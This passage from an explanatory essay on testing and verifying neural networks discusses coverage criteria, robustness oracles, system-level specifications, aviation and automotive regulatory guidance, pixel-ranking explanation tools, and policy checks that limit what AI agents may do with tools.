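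In *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) examined coverage as a way to judge a given test set. They first showed that adding pictures to a set can raise its coverage whether or not the pictures are adversarial. They took 5,000 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection and measured a finer version of neuron coverage, which divides each neuron's range into sections. Coverage was 58.5%. Adding 5,000 adversarial pictures raised it to 63.8%, but adding 5,000 ordinary pictures instead raised it to 64.5%, so the first increase is not good evidence that coverage tracks faults.

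Their main study covered nine combinations of dataset and network. They fixed the size of the test sets at 100, 500 or 1,000 inputs and varied the proportion of adversarial ones. Five neuron-based measures generally lacked even a moderate positive correlation with the share of adversarial inputs or the share of errors. Surprise coverage did better. It measures how widely the tests range from familiar to unfamiliar, judged by how much the network's internal activity differs from its activity on the training data. One version had at least a moderate correlation in more than half of the nine cases.

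Even a correlation would not be conclusive. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) points out that high neuron coverage may only mean that the tests share the training data's biases. If no training picture contains snow, the network may never learn features for snow, and a test set without snow could still reach full coverage.

### Evidence on the MC/DC variants

There is much less evidence about the criteria Kroening and his co-authors proposed. Chen and colleagues left them out of their main study and tested them only in a small additional experiment, because the criteria take so long to compute that they are hard to apply to large datasets and networks. The main study's negative results therefore apply to neuron coverage and its close variants, and do not show whether the MC/DC variants predict faults.

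Youcheng Sun, lead author of the criteria, later co-authored *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022), which evaluates MC/DC variants alongside neuron coverage. It concludes that many existing measures are insensitive to how varied a test set is or how well it detects defects.

*Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* also objects that the MC/DC variants assume a fully connected, feed-forward network. That is only partly right, because Sun and colleagues applied them to convolutional networks, including VGG16. The variants would still need new definitions for recurrent networks and attention-based ones, such as current language models.

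The MC/DC variants do have some properties that a newer criterion, Neural Coverage, lacks. Neural Coverage dates from 2023 and measures how widely neurons' outputs vary. In a review of it, *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argue that coverage should never fall when someone adds a test, should not depend on the order of the tests, and should have a known maximum so that testers know when to stop.

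Neural Coverage meets none of the three requirements. If two tests give a neuron the values 10 and −10, the variance is 100, but adding tests with values 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. Its designers suggested ignoring any test that does not raise the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests, and it varied by up to 10.42% in Kim and colleagues' experiments. Sign-sign coverage meets all three requirements, because a covered pair stays covered and the maximum is 100%. It therefore measures progress consistently, whether or not it predicts faults.

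Several of the alternatives take too many computing resources to use on language models. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, found that neuron coverage was practical to compute but surprise coverage was not, since it needs the model's internal activity on all of its training data. Storing that activity for 8,000 queries took 5.2 terabytes. They also found that coverage differed between kinds of query, which could help sort queries but does not measure how many faults remain. Their comparison did not include the MC/DC variants.

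### From single neurons to sets of neurons

Huang and colleagues concede much of this. An input to an ordinary program follows one path, which a single variable can often determine. In a neural network, many neurons produce the answer together, and one neuron can rarely change it alone. They conclude that coverage based on single neurons "does not examine the actual functionality" of a network, and they call for careful validation of coverage-based testing.

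They propose using sets of neurons as the basic unit instead, so that a path becomes a sequence of sets. The definitions of the four criteria already allow this, and Huang and colleagues describe the work by Sun and colleagues as a preliminary study. Choosing the sets is difficult because a layer of only 100 neurons has more than 10³⁰ possible sets. They expect research on interpreting networks to help, and the 2022 overview describes a similar plan to build measures from activation patterns that have a recognisable meaning.

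The VGG16 experiment showed that the search can handle sets of neurons in a large network. Its condition sets were arbitrary, so it did not test whether coverage would predict faults better if each set stood for something recognisable, such as a wheel or a traffic light, and that question is still open.

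## What to check when there is no specification

A proof or a test needs a statement of what the network should do. For an image classifier, the natural requirement is that it classifies each image as a person would. Sun and colleagues write this as f̂(x) = f(x) for every possible input x, where f̂ is the function the network computes and f stands for perfect human perception. Nobody can write f down, and testing the network against it on every input is also impossible, because there are too many inputs and human labelling is expensive.

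The lack of a specification is inherent in machine learning. The University of York's *The importance of intent* points out that machine learning is useful where developers can collect examples of the behaviour they want but cannot describe it precisely.

### The proxy oracle

Sun and colleagues therefore use a substitute test oracle, which they call a pragmatic compromise. They take a finite set of pictures that people have labelled correctly. A new picture passes if it lies within a chosen distance of one of these and the network gives both the same label. A computer can judge thousands of tests this way without anyone looking at the new pictures. All the testing methods that Huang and colleagues surveyed check local robustness in some form, so they share this oracle's weaknesses.

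A network can pass a robustness check and still be inaccurate. A classifier that labels every picture "cat" is perfectly stable, because no change to a picture alters its answer, but if there are ten equally common labels, it is right only 10% of the time. This flaw in the check is easy to fix by counting only pictures that the network labels both correctly and robustly, as some verification studies do.

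Inputs far from any labelled picture are a harder problem. In the MNIST digit collection, each picture has 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1. If every pixel can change by up to 0.1, the region around one picture fills at most 0.2⁷⁸⁴ of the space of possible pictures, or about one part in 10⁵⁴⁸. Most of that space is visual noise that no camera would produce, so the fraction exaggerates the problem. But the same digit in someone else's handwriting will usually lie outside the region, so local robustness around the first picture gives no guarantee about the second.

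Huang and colleagues accept that a network may fail on inputs far from its training data. For safety-critical uses, they want a way to identify such inputs when the network still labels them confidently. They suggest monitoring the network during use, for example by watching its activation patterns. Such a monitor can flag an unfamiliar input, but it cannot supply the right label.

The oracle also depends on a mathematical distance that may not match human judgement. Moving a handwritten digit sideways by one pixel doesn't change how a person reads it, yet pixels at the edge of a stroke can go from black to white, which is the maximum distance if we measure the largest change to any pixel. Counting changed pixels can also mislead. Closing the gaps in a 3 to make an 8 might take a dozen pixels, while slightly brightening the picture changes all 784 and leaves the digit as it was. Huang and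 colleagues list finding better distance measures as an open challenge. They mention one based on the structure of the image, but say it takes a lot of computation.

### Requirements from the data or from the whole system

Huang and colleagues suggest that specifications might come from the training data, for instance from how the samples are distributed across the input space, but they give no method for deriving them. A specification obtained this way would also have the same gaps as the data.

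They also suggest working down from the system that contains the network. A self-driving car uses conventional software for planning and learned components for perception, and the planning software can help determine what perception has to deliver. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, go further and argue that the learned component may not need a formal specification. Their example is a car that must keep a minimum distance from any object while moving. Engineers can state this property exactly without defining a pedestrian.

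A simple calculation can turn such a requirement into one for the network. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second, takes half a second to react and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. It covers 10 metres before braking and 40 metres while braking. To stop 5 metres short of a stationary object, it must detect the object from at least 55 metres away. The network breaks this requirement if it misses a cyclist or a pedestrian at that distance, but not if it mistakes a cyclist for a pedestrian. If the camera takes ten pictures a second, the car travels 2 metres between pictures, so it can tolerate a few missed detections if it has some distance to spare.

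That tolerance matters because reliability targets for whole systems are high. Huang and colleagues give the example of a system that operates correctly for the next 100 days with probability above 99%. A car that drives for an hour a day and processes ten pictures a second would process 3.6 million pictures over those 100 days. If errors were independent and a single one counted as failure, meeting this target would require an error rate below about one in 360 million pictures. No classifier discussed so far comes anywhere near this, so the rest of the system has to tolerate individual errors.

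Seshia and colleagues concede that the approach needs a model of the environment, which is hard to build. In rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible even to list everything that matters. A model that allows for any conceivable behaviour would produce so many false alarms that the verification would be useless. Seshia and colleagues propose finding assumptions about the environment that are enough to guarantee the property and that the car can check as it drives. As of 2017, they had done this only in simple cases.

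The checking also depends on perception. If the camera network misses a pedestrian, a monitor that relies on the same network will report that the road is clear. An independent radar would help, because it can measure the distance to an object without recognising it. Specifying the whole system therefore reduces the perception problem but does not remove it.

Khlaaf and Ryan, in *Verification of the learned model*, are more sceptical about what formal verification can contribute. They wrote the guidance at Adelard, a safety consultancy, for developers of autonomous vehicles. Formal methods traditionally depend on engineers being able to determine what a system does from how they designed and built it. Khlaaf and Ryan argue that engineers cannot do this for machine learning, because the design determines how the system learns but not what it will learn. They cite a 2003 NASA paper for this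 point, which is therefore much older than current networks.

They object to local robustness in particular because the regions are arbitrary and nobody can list in advance every input that will need one. They doubt that local robustness could support any definite claim in an assurance case. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, treat robustness to small changes as an important low-level requirement for certification.

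Khlaaf and Ryan are right about isolated proofs. A large set of proofs is more useful if the pictures are a representative sample of what the system will encounter. The share of pictures on which the network is provably correct and stable then estimates the share in service. That estimate could support a claim about small sensor errors, but not one about fog unless the sample included fog.

They accept formal verification where a mathematical specification exists, as it does for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. They also show that conventional analysis can find faults in the code around a network, which training would not fix. They ran an industrial bug-finding tool on YOLO, an object detector, and found memory leaks and unchecked memory operations that could load wrong but plausible weights. Another flaw, in demonstration code for a live camera, could corrupt a picture while the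 network was processing it.

### What regulators ask for

In a paper for a September 2026 conference, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) says it may be difficult to describe a data-driven system's behaviour fully by passing requirements down, as conventional development does. Its guidance compensates by setting requirements for the data, the operating conditions and measured performance.

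The second issue of that guidance, from March 2024, uses the term operational design domain for the conditions in which the learned component is meant to work. For safety-related uses, the test data must not include any data used in development, and should ideally come from the real world. The manufacturer must show that the trained model stays stable under expected disturbances, such as sensor noise, throughout the domain. Further tests cover adverse weather, inputs from outside the domain and adversarial examples. EASA does not accept systems that keep learning in service.

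The guidance calls for an analysis confirming that the tests cover every requirement, but none of its objectives for verifying a trained model calls for neuron coverage or an equivalent of MC/DC. It describes formal methods as a promising way to show robustness, but one that appears limited to local evaluations. It also suggests using them to search for adversarial examples to add to the training data. The verifier would then supply test cases instead of guarantees.

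EASA also asks for a bound on the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's error rate in development and in operation. One classic bound uses the VC dimension, *d*, which is the largest number of inputs that a family of models can label in every possible way. With N training examples, the gap is smaller than

√((d ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N)

with probability above 1 − δ. For d = 100,000, a million examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is 55 percentage points, which is useless. A hundred million examples would lower it to about 9 points. EASA concedes that such bounds are often too large for neural networks and points to bounds from a large separate test set instead. With 10,000 independent test pictures, a standard bound of this kind (Hoeffding's inequality) says with 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most 1.2 points above the measured one, however large the network is. This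 holds only if the test pictures come from the same conditions as those in service, and it concerns the average error rate, not any particular picture.

Formal proof has been tried at least once within this framework. In 2023, EASA and Collins Aerospace's *IPC Project ForMuLA* applied formal methods to a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings. The project concluded that these methods can help assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but that the tools need to scale better. Such an estimator is easier to specify than a classifier because engineers can require, for example, that more wear never increases the predicted life, even though they may not know the right answer for every bearing.

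EASA's rules are still changing. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. In June 2026 it released a third issue of the guidance for comment, adding reinforcement learning and systems that can operate without a human present (EASA, 2026). Manufacturers also have to work out for themselves how to meet the objectives. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines yet specify which tools and methods to use.

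The aviation industry's own standard, ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, is still a draft. The committee planned to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives a target of 31 December. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) presentation describes a draft that covers only supervised learning completed before deployment. The draft also excludes functions whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, which are those above assurance level C, the middle of aviation's five levels. MC/DC is compulsory for conventional software only at the highest level, so the first edition does not have to specify a replacement for neural networks.

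The presentation says "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". It sets requirements for performance, data quality and process, but does not mention structural coverage of the network or formal proof.

For cars, the main document is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, published in December 2024. It is a "publicly available specification", which is less settled than a full international standard. ISO's summary says that it covers how to derive safety requirements, the quality and completeness of data, verification and validation, and the evidence for an assurance argument. The summary names no coverage criterion. The document says that it deals with machine learning in general and does not focus on the details of methods such as deep neural networks.

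ISO/PAS 8800 appears to be more favourable to proof than the aviation guidance. Fink, Adiego and colleagues report in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* that it and two related documents recommend formal methods for high-risk systems. They describe a procedure in which a safety engineer states a requirement, a control engineer makes it concrete, and a specialist in formal methods translates it into logic. This works well for a rule such as "the temperature must never go above 60°C". A pedestrian detector has no such obvious limit, so the recommendation does not supply the missing specification for perception.

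### Explanation as the other half of trust

In the survey's formula, trust also requires an explanation of what the system does. Huang and colleagues define an explanation of a single decision as a simpler representation of the input that helps a person understand the result. They count it as valid if people would rank it highly enough among the possible explanations, but admit that this ranking is hard to approximate. The definition has the same problem as the ideal requirement for a classifier, because both depend on a human judgement that nobody can write down.

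Kroening worked on a more mechanical approach with Youcheng Sun and Hana Chockler, a computer scientist at King's College London. In *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Statistical Fault Localization* (2020), they and Huang adapted statistical fault localisation, a method for finding bugs. When a program fails some of its tests, the method ranks each line by how strongly running it is associated with failure. The new tool, DeepCover, ranks pixels in much the same way. It repeatedly hides random parts of a picture and records whether the network still gives the original label.

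Suppose 100 of these altered pictures keep the label "panda" and 100 lose it. A pixel on the panda's face might be visible in 90 of the first group and 10 of the second, while a background pixel is visible in 50 of each, so the face pixel ranks much higher. DeepCover then starts from a fully masked picture and restores pixels in order of rank until the network labels the picture "panda" again. The restored pixels are the explanation. On a benchmark where the right region was known, the tool reached 76.7% accuracy, 6% better than the next-best tool.

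In *Explanations for Occluded Images* (2021), Chockler, Kroening and Sun based the ranking on a theory of causation. Suppose a network can recognise a partly hidden bird from either its head or its tail. Hiding only the head doesn't change the output, so the head would seem irrelevant in a simple test. But if the tail is already hidden, hiding the head does change the output. The theory therefore counts the head as a cause and gives it a responsibility of 1/(1 + k), where *k* is the smallest number of other parts that must be hidden before hiding the head makes a difference. Here *k* is 1, so the responsibility is ½. Calculating this exactly takes too much computation for real pictures, so the method divides the picture into regions and examines the important ones more closely. It was much more accurate than existing tools on partly hidden objects and about as good on ordinary pictures.

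An explanation of this kind is evidence about one decision. The restored pixels are enough to produce the label against a masked background, but the network might give another label if the same pixels appeared in a different scene. It might also mislabel the next picture. A correct explanation can also show that the network relies on the wrong part of a picture, for example that it recognises trains by the rails.

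That last case may be the most useful for verification. An engineer who sees it can require that the label not depend on the rails, then test whether the requirement holds. Huang and colleagues hope that interpretability research will supply more specifications in this way.

### Proofs about permissions and generated code

Sometimes the property that matters concerns what a model may do or what it has produced, and people can specify that exactly. In Amazon's policy language Cedar, for example, an administrator writes rules about who may perform which action on which data, and a solver can check a claim about the rules for every possible request. In December 2025 Amazon announced a service that applies Cedar rules to AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. The service checks each request to use a tool before the tool runs.

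Suppose a company wants its customer-service agent never to refund more than $500. A solver can prove that no combination of the refund rules permits a larger refund. If every refund has to pass a check against those rules, the limit holds even when the model misreads a message or a customer tricks it. The proof does not show whether a $400 refund was deserved, because that is a judgement about the customer's case and has no exact specification.

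Code written by a model can also be verified without understanding the model. CBMC, for instance, can check a generated C function just as it checks one written by a person. In *Neural Model Checking*, a network likewise makes a proposal and a solver checks it.

The specification still has to be complete enough to rule out trivial solutions. If it requires only that a sorting function return numbers in ascending order, a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it, much as the classifier that always answers "cat" satisfies local robustness. For sorting, it is easy to add the missing requirement that the output contain exactly the same numbers as the input.
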